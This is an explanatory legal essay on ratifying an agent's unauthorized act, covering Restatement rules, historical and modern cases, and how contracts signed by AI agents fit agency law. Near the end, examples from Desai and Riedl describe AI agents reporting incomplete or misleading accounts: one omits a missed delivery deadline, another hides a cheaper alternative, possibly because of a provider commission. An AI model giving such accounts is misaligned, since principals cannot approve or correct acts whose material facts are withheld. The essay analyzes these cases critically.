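# Ratifying an Agent's Unauthorized Act or Requiring Approval Beforehand

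## Agents, authority and after-the-fact consent

In agency law, ratification is a principal's approval, after the fact, of an unauthorized act done on the principal's behalf. The alternative is prior approval, where the agent asks the principal and gets an answer before doing anything binding. Most dealings need neither, because people give their agents standing authority for ordinary business and hear about the details later, if at all. The choice matters for unusual acts, such as borrowing money, promising to pay somebody else's debt or settling a lawsuit.

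An agent acts on behalf of a principal, which may be a person or an organization, and can change the principal's legal position. The third party is whoever the agent deals with. *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* (Kleinberger, 2011) gives the example of a law student who applies to a building's manager for an apartment. The manager checks and accepts the application, and the owner now has a tenant. The owner is the principal, the manager is the agent, and the student is the third party.

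An agency relationship is easy to create. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarizes American case law, and courts often cite it but need not follow it. Under the Restatement, the principal must show assent to the agent's acting on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control, and the agent must consent. Neither a contract nor payment is necessary. Both parties' assent is judged by their outward conduct, as a reasonable person would interpret it. Kleinberger gives the extreme example of Henry II, who exclaimed within earshot of his barons that he wished somebody would rid him of Thomas Becket. Four of them killed the archbishop. In Kleinberger's analysis, they acted as the king's agents even if he never meant it.

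### Actual and apparent authority

Actual authority is the power that an agent reasonably believes the principal has given, based on the principal's own words or conduct. Kleinberger gives an example set in a hotel bar. Bernice tells Joe that it is happy hour and asks him to order another round and charge it to her, which gives him actual authority to order at happy-hour prices. At the bar, Joe finds that happy hour is over. Charging her the full price would be unreasonable, since she had mentioned the discount, so he tells her from across the room. She waves him on, and he now has authority to order the more expensive round. Getting her prior approval took a few seconds. When asking is that quick, there is little reason to order first and hope that Bernice will not mind.

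Apparent authority depends on the third party's belief, not the agent's. It exists when the third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did. In another of Kleinberger's examples, Rachael owns a service station and makes Sam its general manager. Service station managers ordinarily order batteries and tires, but Rachael tells Sam to leave the ordering to her. Sam orders batteries anyway. The order binds Rachael, and she owes the supplier, because she put Sam in a job that normally carries the power to place it. Sam had the power to bind her but not the right, so he is liable to her for breaching his duty to act only within his actual authority.

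Principals don't list every step of a job, so actual authority also covers, by implication, acts that are incidental to the task, usually accompany it or are reasonably necessary for it. A loan, a guarantee or a settlement is normally none of these. It creates a new debt for the principal or permanently gives up a right, and a principal does not agree to that just by hiring someone to run a shop or argue a case. Kleinberger reproduces a Restatement example in which a photographer lets a business manager endorse and deposit checks. One check bears a printed notice that endorsement releases all claims against the payer, but the manager has no actual authority to release claims. Extraordinary acts of this sort normally need specific authority, meaning the principal's consent to that act or kind of act.

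### What ratification does, and where it comes from

An act without authority does not ordinarily bind the principal and the third party to each other. Trans-Lex's *Agent acting without or outside his authority*, a commentary on the principles of international commercial law, makes an exception for apparent authority and then discusses ratification. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) reproduces the Restatement's definition of ratification as the "affirmance of a prior act done by another", which gives the act effect "as if done by an agent acting with actual authority". The Louisiana Legislature's *Ratification* (1984), an article of the state's civil code, defines ratification as a person's declaration of consent to an obligation that another incurred on his behalf without authority.

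Ratification ordinarily binds both the principal and the third party to the original deal and frees the agent from liability on it. As Kleinberger points out, every other rule for binding a principal through an agent depends on a single moment, that of the transaction. Ratification depends on two, the act and the later approval, and most of the difficulties come from what can happen in between.

Ratification in agency law starts from something an agent has already done in the principal's name. The everyday use of the word can mislead. When American states "ratify" a constitutional amendment, they complete an approval process, and the amendment has no force until they do, which is much closer to prior approval.

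The idea comes from Roman law. Later lawyers drew the rule *ratihabitio mandato comparatur*, meaning that ratification is comparable to a mandate (a commission given in advance), from several passages of the Digest, the sixth-century compilation of Roman legal writing. The Roman texts already left doubt about how far the comparison went. Isola (2015), in *D. 3,5,8 und die Regel ‘ratihabitio mandato comparatur’*, examines a passage in which the jurist Scaevola appears to reject it. For Scaevola, approving business that someone had conducted improperly produced only *negotiorum gestio*, the management of another's affairs without a commission. Yet in another text the jurist Ulpian grants an action on the mandate in the same situation. One proposed explanation is that the rule applied only to dealings with third parties, not to the relationship between principal and agent.

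English lawyers adopted the comparison between ratification and a prior command, and strengthened it. In *Dempsey v. Chambers*, a Massachusetts decision of 1891, Holmes traced the earliest English instances to people who kept property that someone else had wrongfully taken. Judges treated keeping the property as assent and dated that assent back to the taking. By the time of Edward Coke, the English jurist of the early seventeenth century, the verb in the maxim had changed from *comparatur* to *aequiparatur*, so that ratification equalled a prior command instead of merely resembling one. Under the full maxim, ratification also applied retroactively.

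American courts accepted this with few reservations. In *Fleckner v. Bank of the United States* (1823), a bank's cashier had signed a customer's promissory note over to another bank, and the directors confirmed the transfer by resolution about nine months later. When sued on the note, the customer objected that the cashier had lacked authority. The U.S. Supreme Court thought the cashier had been authorized all along, but said that ratification would have been just as decisive, since "no maxim is better settled in reason and law". It added the condition "at all events, where it does not prejudice the rights of strangers".

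In a Massachusetts case, a man who did not work for the coal dealer Chambers delivered Chambers's coal and broke a customer's plate-glass window. Chambers approved the delivery afterward, which made him liable for the window. Holmes followed the precedents to this result, but he admitted that the policy behind them was hard to find and probably belonged to an earlier kind of society.

The House of Lords' *Keighley, Maxsted & Co. v. Durant* (1901) concerned ratification by an undisclosed principal, one whose existence the third party had no reason to suspect. In a remark lawyers still quote, Lord Lindley said there that ratification "rests on a fiction". He reasoned that the law needs no fiction when an agent has authority, but does when it imputes authority afterwards to an agent who had none, and that judges must take care "not to treat this fiction as fact". *The Rule in Bolton v. Lambert*,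 a 1941 article in the *Canadian Bar Review*, quotes the passage and notes that Lindley had sat on the 1889 appeal in which English judges took the fiction about as far as it would go, ruling against a man who had tried to withdraw his offer before the principal ratified. Lindley did not want to abolish the doctrine, which he thought English law had developed to meet commercial needs. But if the prior authority is a useful fiction, the maxim cannot settle how far the fiction should extend, which has to be argued on other grounds.

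### Two doctrines that resemble it

Apparent authority can bind a principal who never consented to the act, or even one who had forbidden it, as Rachael had forbidden the order for batteries. Ratification cannot bind a principal without consent, because it is the principal's own consent, given after the act.

Estoppel depends on a third party's reliance. Under § 2.05 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, a person can be liable without ever having given any sign that the supposed agent had authority. The person must have carelessly or intentionally caused the third party to believe in the agency, or have known of the belief and taken no reasonable steps to correct it. The third party must also have justifiably changed position to its detriment because of that belief. A third party who claims ratification need not show such a loss.

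A principal may appear to have ratified an act when it has not, and a third party may act on that appearance. DeMott notes in *Ratification* that common-law courts will then stop the principal from denying the ratification, and that this can be hard to distinguish from ratification by silence.

The distinction also affects how a principal can enforce an unauthorized contract. In England, only the third party can rely on apparent authority, so a principal that wants to hold the third party to the contract has to ratify it. The American Restatements let the principal rely on apparent authority too, although DeMott found very few reported cases in which one did.

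### Consent and fairness

Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, was the Reporter, or chief drafter, of the third Restatement. Her account of ratification is the most useful guide to its rules because she traces them to two ideas, which often conflict, rather than to one.

The first is the principal's consent. Ratification must express a will to be bound comparable to the consent that creates actual authority, and in one respect the standard is higher. A principal can authorize an agent in advance in general terms, without knowing what deals will follow, but approval after the fact must concern a particular act, and the principal must know the material facts. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western United States, likewise requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve.

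DeMott's example is *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado appeal. A man hurt in a car accident hired an attorney, who settled the claim with the other driver's insurer for $25,000 without authority, cashed the check and disappeared with the money. The client then applied to the state bar's client protection fund, which paid him $25,000. The insurer argued that by keeping this money he had ratified the settlement. The court refused to hold that he clearly had, at least without further inquiry into the facts, because nothing in the papers he signed indicated that accepting the fund's money would approve the settlement.

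The second principle is fairness to the third party. DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option. Before deciding, the principal can see how the market has moved since the agent signed and look for better terms. Meanwhile, the third party may have passed up other opportunities because it believed it had a contract. The option is valuable even if the principal never ratifies, and the principal gets it without paying. Limits on how long a principal may wait, and on whom a late approval may hurt, exist largely to reduce the principal's advantage.

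The two principles explain most, but not all, of the rules. DeMott concludes that the consent principle can support either allowing or forbidding a third party to withdraw before the principal ratifies, and English and American law differ on this point.

### A $100,000 contract

Suppose a company allows its purchasing agent to sign contracts of up to $50,000, and the agent signs a $100,000 service contract in the company's name. The company is the principal and the vendor is the third party. The agent may be an employee or an AI agent, meaning software that carries out tasks for a user. Kleinberger holds that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, which complicates the AI case.

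If the company's own conduct led the vendor reasonably to believe that the purchasing agent could sign for $100,000, apparent authority already binds the company, and the $50,000 limit is a matter between the company and its agent. Otherwise, the company can now approve the contract or repudiate it (refuse to be bound). DeMott reports that most legal systems do not let the company approve the first $50,000 worth and decline the rest, although the consent principle alone might allow it, because this would hold the vendor to a contract that the vendor never made.

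It is natural to picture a manager weighing this up at a desk. In American litigation the argument usually runs the other way: according to DeMott it is almost always the third party who invokes ratification, against a principal who denies it. The company may find the vendor insisting that it has already decided. So the person who opens the signed contract and sees the figure has several questions to answer, preferably before doing anything else, and in this order:

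1. Can I ratify this at all?
2. What must I know before I decide?
3. How do I ratify, and what might count as ratifying even if I did not mean it to?
4. By when must I do it?
5. At whose expense would it be, given that my approval reaches back to the day the agent signed?
6. Should the agent have asked me first? This question is mostly about the next contract, since for this one it is too late to ask.

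## Checking whether the act can be ratified

A principal can ratify an unauthorized act only if the act meets certain legal conditions. Otherwise, a principal who likes the deal has to negotiate a new one. The $100,000 service contract meets these conditions because the purchasing agent signed in the company's name, the company existed at the time, and nothing prevented it from buying services at that price.

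English courts take their conditions for ratification from an 1897 decision, quoted in Estates Gazette's *Webb v Ipswich Borough Council*. The agent must have purported to act for the principal, a competent principal must have existed when the agent acted, and the principal must be legally capable of doing the act itself when it ratifies. The American Restatement has similar conditions in §§ 4.03 and 4.04 but relaxes two of them.

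### Acting for the principal

Under § 4.03, a principal can ratify an act if the person who did it "acted or purported to act as an agent" on the principal's behalf. Purporting to act as an agent means presenting oneself as acting for somebody, truthfully or not, so even an impostor's act can qualify. The requirement stops bystanders from claiming other people's deals. In an example from Chest of Books' *Story Case*, an old American casebook, A buys cotton for himself, and C cannot later "ratify" the purchase and make it his own.

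Unauthorized borrowing can be ratified like other acts. In *English v English and others* (Estates Gazette), a woman's son purported to act for her as well as for himself in a transaction that included a legal charge (a kind of mortgage). She had not authorized anyone to sign the documents for her, but the court held that she later ratified the transaction.

Ratification can fail because the agent purported to act for the wrong principal. In 1987 a council officer in Ipswich wanted control orders, which let a council take over rented houses, on two properties. He got the approval of two councillors and served the orders, and the housing subcommittee ratified them afterwards. The subcommittee had the power to make such orders, but the two councillors did not sit on it. The court rejected the ratification partly because the officer had relied on the councillors for his authority, and so had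 never purported to act for the subcommittee. This problem will rarely arise when an employee signs in a company's name, because the company is a single principal. It is more likely in public bodies that divide their powers among committees.

### Existence, capacity and power

Section 4.04 requires that the principal existed when the agent acted. This usually matters when a founder signs a contract for a company before incorporating it. English courts held in *Kelner v Baxter* (1866) that the company cannot ratify such a contract once it is formed, and Chief Justice Innes recognized the same rule in South African law in *McCullogh v Fernwood Estate Ltd* (vLex). The rule exists because a company could not have authorized anything before it existed. Whoever signed may be treated as a party to the contract instead. In one English case reported by Estates Gazette, the court allowed the firm that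 had signed for an unformed company to enforce the contract itself and keep the deposit.

The principal must also have the capacity to ratify. Suppose a girl's uncle sells her car without authority when she is seventeen, and at eighteen she decides that he got a good price. American law lets her ratify the sale, because § 4.04 requires capacity only at the time of ratification. French, Belgian and Dutch law have the same rule. English and Scots law also require that she had capacity when her uncle made the sale. The second American Restatement had this stricter rule too, but the third dropped it after its drafters found no support for it in contemporary cases.

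DeMott suggests that the stricter rule may come from treating the incorporated company as the typical principal, and so from the ban on ratifying contracts made before incorporation. She considers the rule unwarranted for individuals. The third party committed itself to the deal when the agent made it, and she sees no reason to release the third party because the principal has since come of age or recovered from an incapacity.

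The principal must also have the power to do the act. Under *Section 2312* of the California Civil Code, a ratification is invalid unless the principal could have authorized such an act at the time of ratifying it. English law also requires the principal to have been competent to do the act when the agent did it, according to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 13 Outline answers to problem questions*.

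In a company, this should also limit who can ratify the act on its behalf. If the company's rules reserve guarantees to the board of directors, a sales director cannot authorize a guarantee and should not be able to ratify one either, so the decision has to go to the board.

### Undisclosed principals

Common-law countries disagree about whether the agent must have told the third party that there was a principal. The English rule comes from the House of Lords' decision in *Keighley, Maxsted and Co v Durant* (1901).

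Keighley, Maxsted & Co. authorized Roberts, a corn merchant, to buy wheat at a set price for himself and them jointly. He couldn't get it at that price, so he agreed to pay Durant more, buying in his own name without mentioning anyone else. He told Keighley, Maxsted the next day and they approved. After the price of wheat fell, they refused to go through with the purchase, and Durant sued them.

The Court of Appeal thought that Durant had a case. *Ratification and Undisclosed Principals* (Rochvarg, 1989) explains that the court combined two accepted rules. A principal who authorizes a contract beforehand can sue and be sued on it even if the agent never mentions him, and ratification is equivalent to prior authority. It seemed to follow that a principal who approves afterwards should be in the same position.

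All eight Law Lords disagreed with the Court of Appeal, each in a separate opinion. Lord Lindley explained that an authorized contract really is the undisclosed principal's own, although its form hides this. Roberts had no authority to pay the higher price, so the only contract was between him and Durant. Lord Shand objected that the Court of Appeal's rule would let an agent decide afterwards, based on what he had been thinking, whether a contract was his alone or someone else's as well. Lord Davey thought that an existing agency can be proved, but that proving an intention "locked up in the mind of the contractor" would require inquiring into his state of mind on the day of the contract.

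The second American Restatement followed the English rule that an undisclosed principal cannot ratify, and the third rejected it. DeMott explains that the change rests on the principal's consent, since an undisclosed principal should be as free as any other to choose whether to ratify. Ratification does give the third party rights and obligations toward a stranger, but so does a contract that an undisclosed principal authorized in advance. Rochvarg had argued for the change in 1989, partly because he thought nobody relied on the old rule. He also pointed out that the English case concerned only whether the principal was liable, but lawyers then treated it as authority for stopping principals from enforcing contracts as well.

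The Lords' worry about judging an agent's unstated intentions is reasonable when a principal is trying to enforce a deal. If the market rose, an agent who had signed for himself could agree with a friend to say that the deal had been for the friend all along. The American rule still requires that the agent acted for the principal, so the friend would have to lie, but the risk remains because a court would have to catch the lie.

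The worry fits the wheat case less well. Roberts reported the purchase the next day, and Keighley, Maxsted agreed to it before the price fell, so the rule let them out of a bad bargain. DeMott points out that because undisclosed principals cannot ratify under the English rule, a third party cannot use ratification to hold them to a contract. In England and South Africa, and perhaps in Scotland, the principal should therefore first check whether the agent signed as an agent.

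### When the actor was a stranger

Two Ninth Circuit decisions, fourteen months apart, reached different results on whether a company can ratify the act of someone it never hired. Both concerned the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts automated calls and texts to mobile phones without the recipient's consent. In each case, the plaintiff wanted to hold a company liable for messages from someone further down a chain of contractors. American ratification law applies to wrongful acts as well as to contracts, and DeMott thinks it matters more for wrongful acts.

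In the Ninth Circuit's *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), the plaintiff had received a text message offering a loan. Three payday lenders had agreements with LeadPile, a company that bought and sold the names of likely customers. LeadPile got names from Click Media, which paid AC Referral, the firm that sent the text. Before the lawsuit, nobody at AC Referral had heard of LeadPile or the lenders. The court held that AC Referral had been neither an agent nor a purported agent of LeadPile or the lenders, so they could not ratify its texts even if they had benefited from them. AC Referral was Click Media's agent, but Click Media was not liable because it did not know enough about the unlawful texting.

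In the Ninth Circuit case *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc.* (2019), a borrower claimed that after she stopped repaying her student loans, debt collectors called her every 30 to 40 minutes on a number she had not provided for the loans. USA Funds owned the loans, and a servicing company, Navient, had hired the collectors. USA Funds had no contract with the collectors and argued that it could not have ratified anything without an agency relationship.

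Two of the three judges disagreed. Relying on the Restatement, they held that ratification can create an agency where none existed, if the actor "is not an agent but pretends to be". The collectors had told borrowers that USA Funds owned the loans, and had negotiated, deferred and accepted payments on its behalf without asking it. The judges held that a jury could find from this that the collectors had purported to be agents of USA Funds, and sent the case back.

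Judge Bybee, dissenting, was willing to assume that ratification could create an agency, but he objected that the evidence did not show that USA Funds had known of the unlawful calls and approved them. He also objected that the majority had come close to imposing strict liability. The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in May 2019 but amended its opinion. The amendment explained that an earlier decision USA Funds had relied on applied California agency law, which differs from the Restatement and from federal common law. So *Henderson* may not help in a dispute that state law governs.

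*A Radical Change to Ratification* (2019), by the law firm Proskauer, advises companies to monitor contractors all along the chain, including those they have no contract with. The advice is sensible, but the principle was less radical than the title suggests. Section 4.03 already covered people who merely purport to be agents, and the court in *Kristensen* had applied the same test.

*Henderson* accepted fairly ordinary conduct as enough to show that someone purported to act as an agent. The collectors named USA Funds and took money for it, whereas the text message in *Kristensen* named no lender. Collectors routinely tell people whose debt they are collecting, so much outsourced collection work would probably meet the same standard.

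### When the agent is software

All of this assumes that a person or an organization did the act. Suppose an AI agent signs the $100,000 contract. The Restatement does not count a computer program as an agent, and *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency* (Kleinberger, 2011) calls the statutory term "electronic agent" oxymoronic. Under a literal reading of § 4.03, the company would then have nothing to ratify, like the lenders in *Kristensen*. Lawyers have three ways around this, which differ greatly in how much they rely on ratification.

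The simplest approach is to treat what the software does as the user's own act. Under § 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute that 49 American states have enacted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, regard it as settled that AI agents can make contracts for their users this way. The federal E-SIGN Act likewise protects contracts made through electronic agents, as long as the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The law firm Baker McKenzie, in a 2026 client alert, reads this clause as leaving courts to decide when attribution is appropriate.

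If the act is the user's own, there is nothing to ratify. The company has signed for $100,000, much as if a manager had clicked the wrong button, and it can escape the contract, if at all, through the law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood imagine an AI agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. She might escape the contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, hurt her materially and was not a risk she bore. She would also have to show either that the hotel had reason to know of the mistake, perhaps from a reservation note mentioning Texas, or that enforcing the booking would be unconscionable. Stern and Greenwood leave open whether people accept the risk of such mistakes simply by using the software.

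Under UETA § 10, a party may be able to undo a transaction made in error if the other party ignored an agreed security procedure that would have caught the error. Section 10(2) also lets an individual undo an automated transaction made in error if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the error promptly and must not have benefited from the transaction. The parties cannot waive this right by contract.

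Stern and Greenwood apply § 10(2) to a shopping assistant that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They advise providers to let customers review and correct purchases. A customer who could do so but doesn't has "arguably adopted the transaction as final". They think this gives the provider a strong argument for ratification.

This argument has several problems. The drafters of § 10(2) were concerned with a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's software, such as a shopper who types 100 instead of 1 on a retailer's website. It is unclear whether the section covers errors by the customer's own AI agent. If the purchase was the customer's own act, a customer who does nothing may lose a right to cancel but has not ratified anything, because the act never lacked authority. If the purchase was unauthorized, the customer would have to know the facts to ratify it, and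 would not learn them from a review screen they hadn't read. Stern and Greenwood also recommend that the review happen before the purchase becomes final. A customer who checks an order at that stage and lets it proceed is much closer to approving it in advance than to ratifying it.

Another way to fit AI agents into agency law is to treat the software's provider as the agent. Stern and Greenwood think a court might do this, depending on how the customer set up the software and what terms the customer accepted. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted anonymously to a 2026 machine-learning conference, reaches the same result by elimination. The software cannot be the provider's subagent, because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal and put the principal's interests before the provider's. In one of the paper's examples, a fictitious literary agency uses AI agents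 to pitch manuscripts to publishers. The author is the principal, and the literary agency is the agent. By contrast, someone who books a flight through an airline's own AI agent is only a third party dealing with the airline, and has no agent whose act needs ratifying.

Ratification has the largest role when the provider is treated as the agent. A provider can exceed its authority as a human broker can, and the customer can then approve or repudiate the result. In American law, approval normally waives the principal's claims against the agent. But some providers will deny that they are agents. Agents owe demanding duties of loyalty, and Stern and Greenwood expect that providers may prefer to call themselves independent contractors. A company that builds and runs its own AI agent has no outside provider to treat as the agent.

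A court could also apply the agency rules by analogy, as though the software were an employee. Baker McKenzie suggests looking at the permissions, credentials and instructions that the company gave the AI agent, and at how the company presented the agent's authority to others. On this approach, the company can ratify or repudiate the $100,000 contract unless apparent authority already binds it.

The analogy is weakest when the company repudiates. A vendor who has dealt with an unauthorized human agent can usually pursue that person for its loss, but software has no money and cannot be sued. The vendor would have to recover from the provider or bear the loss itself. A court might well think it fairer to attribute the act to the company that chose to use the software. Attribution would also stop the company from keeping the contracts that turned out well while invoking the $50,000 limit against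 the others.

It is hard to establish whether any court has ruled on the ratification of an AI agent's act. Baker McKenzie found few American decisions that explicitly refer to AI agents, and its client alert discusses none on ratification. The early test case in the alert concerns computer access. An online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent that had used customers' accounts. At a preliminary stage, the trial court rejected the argument that an AI agent necessarily inherits its user's permission to enter a site. The injunction against the developer is on hold pending an appeal. A short alert could easily miss a trial-court ruling, and later decisions may exist, so the question is best treated as unsettled.

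A company that is happy with the contract its AI agent signed can largely avoid the question of whether the act can be ratified by confirming the contract to the vendor in writing. If the contract already bound the company, the letter does no harm. If it did not, the letter should ratify it or, at worst, serve as an offer of a new contract on the same terms, provided that whoever writes it has the power to make such a contract and knows what the AI agent agreed to.

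## Learning the facts before deciding

Confirming the $100,000 contract in writing is safe only if the person who signs the letter knows what the purchasing agent agreed to. Under § 4.06 of the Restatement, a ratification does not bind a principal who was unaware that they lacked knowledge of material facts about the agent's act. A manager who approves the contract believing that it runs for one year may be able to get out of it if it runs for five, but probably not if the manager knew that nobody had checked how long it runs.

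A principal must know the material facts to ratify, whatever form the ratification takes. In *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, Harris (2024) studied fifteen Supreme Court cases and concluded that courts can justifiably hold a principal to an unauthorized contract if the principal approved the agent's actions, tried to take advantage of them or waited too long to object, but only if the principal knew the material facts.

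Whoever claims ratification has to prove that the principal knew the facts. That is usually the third party, here the vendor, which would have to show what the company knew, largely from the company's own emails and files.

### How much the principal must know

The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, requires more knowledge than the Restatement does. It makes a principal liable only for acts approved "while in possession of full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". Read literally, this would excuse almost every principal, because nobody knows every relevant event behind a contract. It would even excuse a principal who deliberately left the attachments unread, because that principal would lack full knowledge.

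The drafters probably did not mean to go that far. They revised the instruction in March 2025, but the decisions they cite for it date from 1963 and 1974, and the court applied the Restatement's rule in *Kristensen*, the 2018 case about text messages advertising loans. A vendor suing a company that chose not to investigate should ask the judge to add the Restatement's exception to the instruction.

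For ratification, the Restatement requires knowledge only of material facts, and one of its rules on loyalty suggests a test for them. Under § 8.06 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent seeking the principal's consent to a conflict of interest must disclose facts that "would reasonably affect the principal's judgment". By that test, a fact would be material to ratification if knowing it could reasonably have changed the decision to approve.

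An agent's unexpected promise is easily important enough that the principal must know about it to ratify it. Page's *The Law Of Contracts*, an old American treatise, describes a railroad's claim agent who settled with an injured man for a sum of money and a job for life. The railroad paid the money and employed the man for a while, but this did not ratify the promise of permanent employment unless the railroad knew about it.

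An agent's theft can be material too. In *Prentiss v. Nelson*, an 1897 Minnesota decision, a man named Oblinger negotiated a sale of Nelson's property and pocketed $500. The court said the contract would not have bound Nelson even if he had ratified it, because he did not know about the $500.

Page would not let a principal escape a ratified contract because of a mistake about a separate contract that the principal made with someone else in order to perform it. Suppose a company ratifies a service contract that requires it to provide office space for the vendor's staff, but it has misunderstood its lease with the landlord. The company still has to honor the service contract.

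The principal also needs to know what the agent told the third party. DeMott points out that a principal who ratifies a contract becomes liable for the means the agent used to get it, including misrepresentations. If the purchasing agent won a discount by falsely telling the vendor that the company would double its order next year, the company cannot keep the discount and disown the statement.

### Knowing the facts but not their legal effect

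A principal can know what happened and still not realize that keeping a payment may count as approval. This was the difficulty in *Siener v. Zeff* (Colorado Court of Appeals, 2008), in which an attorney settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 and stole the money. Siener, the client, knew about the settlement and the theft when he applied to the client protection fund. The trial court ruled that he had ratified the settlement by taking the fund's $25,000, and dismissed his lawsuit over the accident.

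On appeal, the defendants first argued that Siener had accepted the benefits of the settlement. The court replied that accepting them would ratify the settlement only if he knew it would have that effect. The fund that paid him existed to reduce the losses that dishonest attorneys cause, and it was repaying him for a theft. Under its rules, he gave up his rights to the stolen $25,000 but not his claim for his injuries. He could therefore take the money and still reject the settlement. Courts in New York and Michigan had reached similar results for clients of dishonest attorneys.

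The defendants also argued that Siener had relied on the settlement in his application to the fund. Someone who sues on an unauthorized contract normally ratifies it, but Siener had not sued the attorney or the insurer. Finally, the defendants argued that he had failed to repudiate the settlement in time. The court answered that he had applied to the fund without a lawyer and that nothing in the record showed he knew he could repudiate.

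The evidence was mixed. Siener wrote in his application that he never agreed to settle for that amount, and he told the insurer that he intended to pursue his claims. But he also acknowledged the fund's check as "full reimbursement", and in an affidavit he called the stolen money his portion of the settlement proceeds. The appeal court sent the question back and instructed the trial court to answer it before any trial.

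If the trial court found no ratification, Siener could continue his case only by putting the $25,000 into escrow, where a neutral holder would keep it until the case ended. If he then won nothing, the insurer would get the money back. If he won $10,000, he would keep that much and the insurer would get back the other $15,000. If he won $60,000, he would keep the $25,000 and the insurer would owe him $35,000 more. This arrangement let Siener reject the settlement without recovering the same money twice.

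The Colorado decision goes further than § 4.06, which concerns knowledge of facts. The court cited D.C. Circuit and Maryland decisions that require the principal to know that he can refuse the transaction. That requirement makes most sense when the principal's conduct is ambiguous, as cashing the fund's check was, and less sense when the principal writes "we approve the contract." The court also thought that filing a lawsuit based on an unauthorized contract would usually show that the principal understood the consequences. A company with its own lawyers should not expect to avoid ratification by saying that it did not know the law.

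### Approving without looking

A principal who approves an act knowing that facts are missing takes the risk that those facts are unfavorable. In *Kristensen*, the Ninth Circuit used an illustration from the Restatement. An agent buys a chandelier without authority, and the principal knows it came from an old building but ratifies the purchase without inspecting it. If the chandelier needs expensive rewiring, the principal has to pay for it.

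In a second illustration, a customer writes that it is increasing its order because of the seller's new return policy and improved quality. The seller knows that neither exists. If it ratifies the contract without asking what its agent told the customer, it takes the risk that the agent lied.

In *Currie v. Land Title Bank & Trust Co* (1939), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania applied the same principle to a man who had approved a favor for a friend. Currie was traveling in Europe in early 1930 when a former colleague's lender demanded more security for her loan. Currie's broker, Parrish, had Currie's bank transfer fifty of Currie's shares, worth about $7,000, to her account without authority to do so. Parrish personally guaranteed the bank against loss and wrote to Currie that he hoped Currie would approve, adding "I will take care of it if you do not." Currie replied that it was all right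 and asked whether she shouldn't reduce her holdings. The lender later sold the shares to cover her debt, and Currie sued his bank.

Currie said he had never dreamed her account was in such bad shape, and a jury found for him. The state's highest court reversed, reasoning that Currie must have known his risk depended on the condition of her account and could have asked about it before answering. He also said he had thought Parrish's guarantee protected him rather than the bank. The court found the letter too plain for that, so misreading a clear disclosure did not count as lacking the facts. Unlike Siener, Currie had also learned from the letter that he was free to refuse.

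Courts have to decide whether a principal knew it lacked some of the facts, which principals seldom admit. Under the Restatement's commentary, which the Colorado court quoted, a judge or jury "may conclude" that the principal chose to go ahead without the facts if it knew of things that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. The Ninth Circuit came closer to a rule that a principal who knew of such things and did not investigate has taken the risk of not knowing the facts. The difference affects a manager who honestly overlooks a warning sign. Since § 4.06 depends on what the principal actually knew, the commentary's milder reading seems better.

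Even the stricter version requires a real warning sign. Click Media's contract allowed the firm that sent the loan texts to advertise by text message and required it to obey the law. The plaintiff argued that this should have prompted Click Media to check. The court disagreed because text marketing was commonplace and knowing about it gave no reason to suspect anything unlawful.

### Undoing a ratification made in ignorance

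Suppose the company confirms the contract and then finds that the purchasing agent had also agreed to use no other vendor for five years. Under *Ca. Civ. Code § 2314*, a principal can rescind a ratification made "with an imperfect knowledge of the material facts of the transaction ratified". The only other ground for rescission is that the principal's consent was defective in a way that would undermine a contract, so the company could not rescind because the market price fell. Guam's *18 GCA § 20211* copies the California text word for word.

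The Restatement treats the ratification as not binding, whereas under the California section it seems to stand until the principal rescinds it. Courts have not always distinguished the two rules. In *Dean v. Bassett*, an 1881 California case, one side challenged a jury instruction that treated a ratification made in ignorance as having no effect. The court found no error, because a principal "must be acquainted with that which has actually been done". The company should object as soon as it learns about the five-year promise, because silence after that could amount to consent.

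A principal who has used what an agent bought may still object to the purchase. In *Martin v. Hickman* (Arkansas, 1897), a principal received and sold property before learning that his agent had exceeded his authority in buying it. The court held that receiving and benefiting from the property did not ratify the purchase.

The third party's reliance is a more serious obstacle. Page lets a principal who ratified without knowing the facts escape the ratification and the contract, but perhaps not if the third party has relied on the ratification in good faith. If the vendor hired two engineers after getting the company's letter, the company may still be bound by the contract. Section 2314 has no such exception, but estoppel could lead to the same result. This seems fair because the company could have read the contract before sending the letter, and the vendor couldn't have known that it hadn't.

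### When the facts come from an AI agent

A company often learns what its AI agent did from a summary the agent wrote. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a user who asks for a document to reach an office by 9 a.m. the next day, says it is urgent and sets no price limit. The agent replies that it sent the document by FedEx for $150, with a tracking number and delivery before 10:00 a.m. The price may surprise the user, and Desai and Riedl suggest that the system could explain that it chose this service because the request was urgent and set no price limit.

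The delivery time may be the more important fact. The user asked for 9:00, but the notice promises only 10:00 and doesn't point out the difference. A user who sees the notice and is content to pay $150 might not realize this until the document arrives late. After *Currie*, it would be hard to argue that the fact was missing.

A more useful report would cover the choice made, the alternatives, the terms accepted and the cost of cancelling. In a hypothetical case, the AI agent might report that it booked an overnight service for $150 that could miss the 9:00 deadline, and that a local courier would have delivered by 8:30 for $210. It would also report that the carrier refunds only the shipping fee if the document is late, and that the user can cancel without charge until the 6 p.m. pickup. The user could then decide in a minute whether to approve the shipment, and would know how long the decision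 could wait.

Reports tend to leave out the alternatives, and a principal is unlikely to notice the omission. In another of Desai and Riedl's examples, a user wants a phonograph for under $450 and the AI agent buys one for $350. An identical model was available elsewhere for $300, but the AI agent's provider may earn a commission from the more expensive seller. If the user were told only the price, the purchase would look like a good deal.

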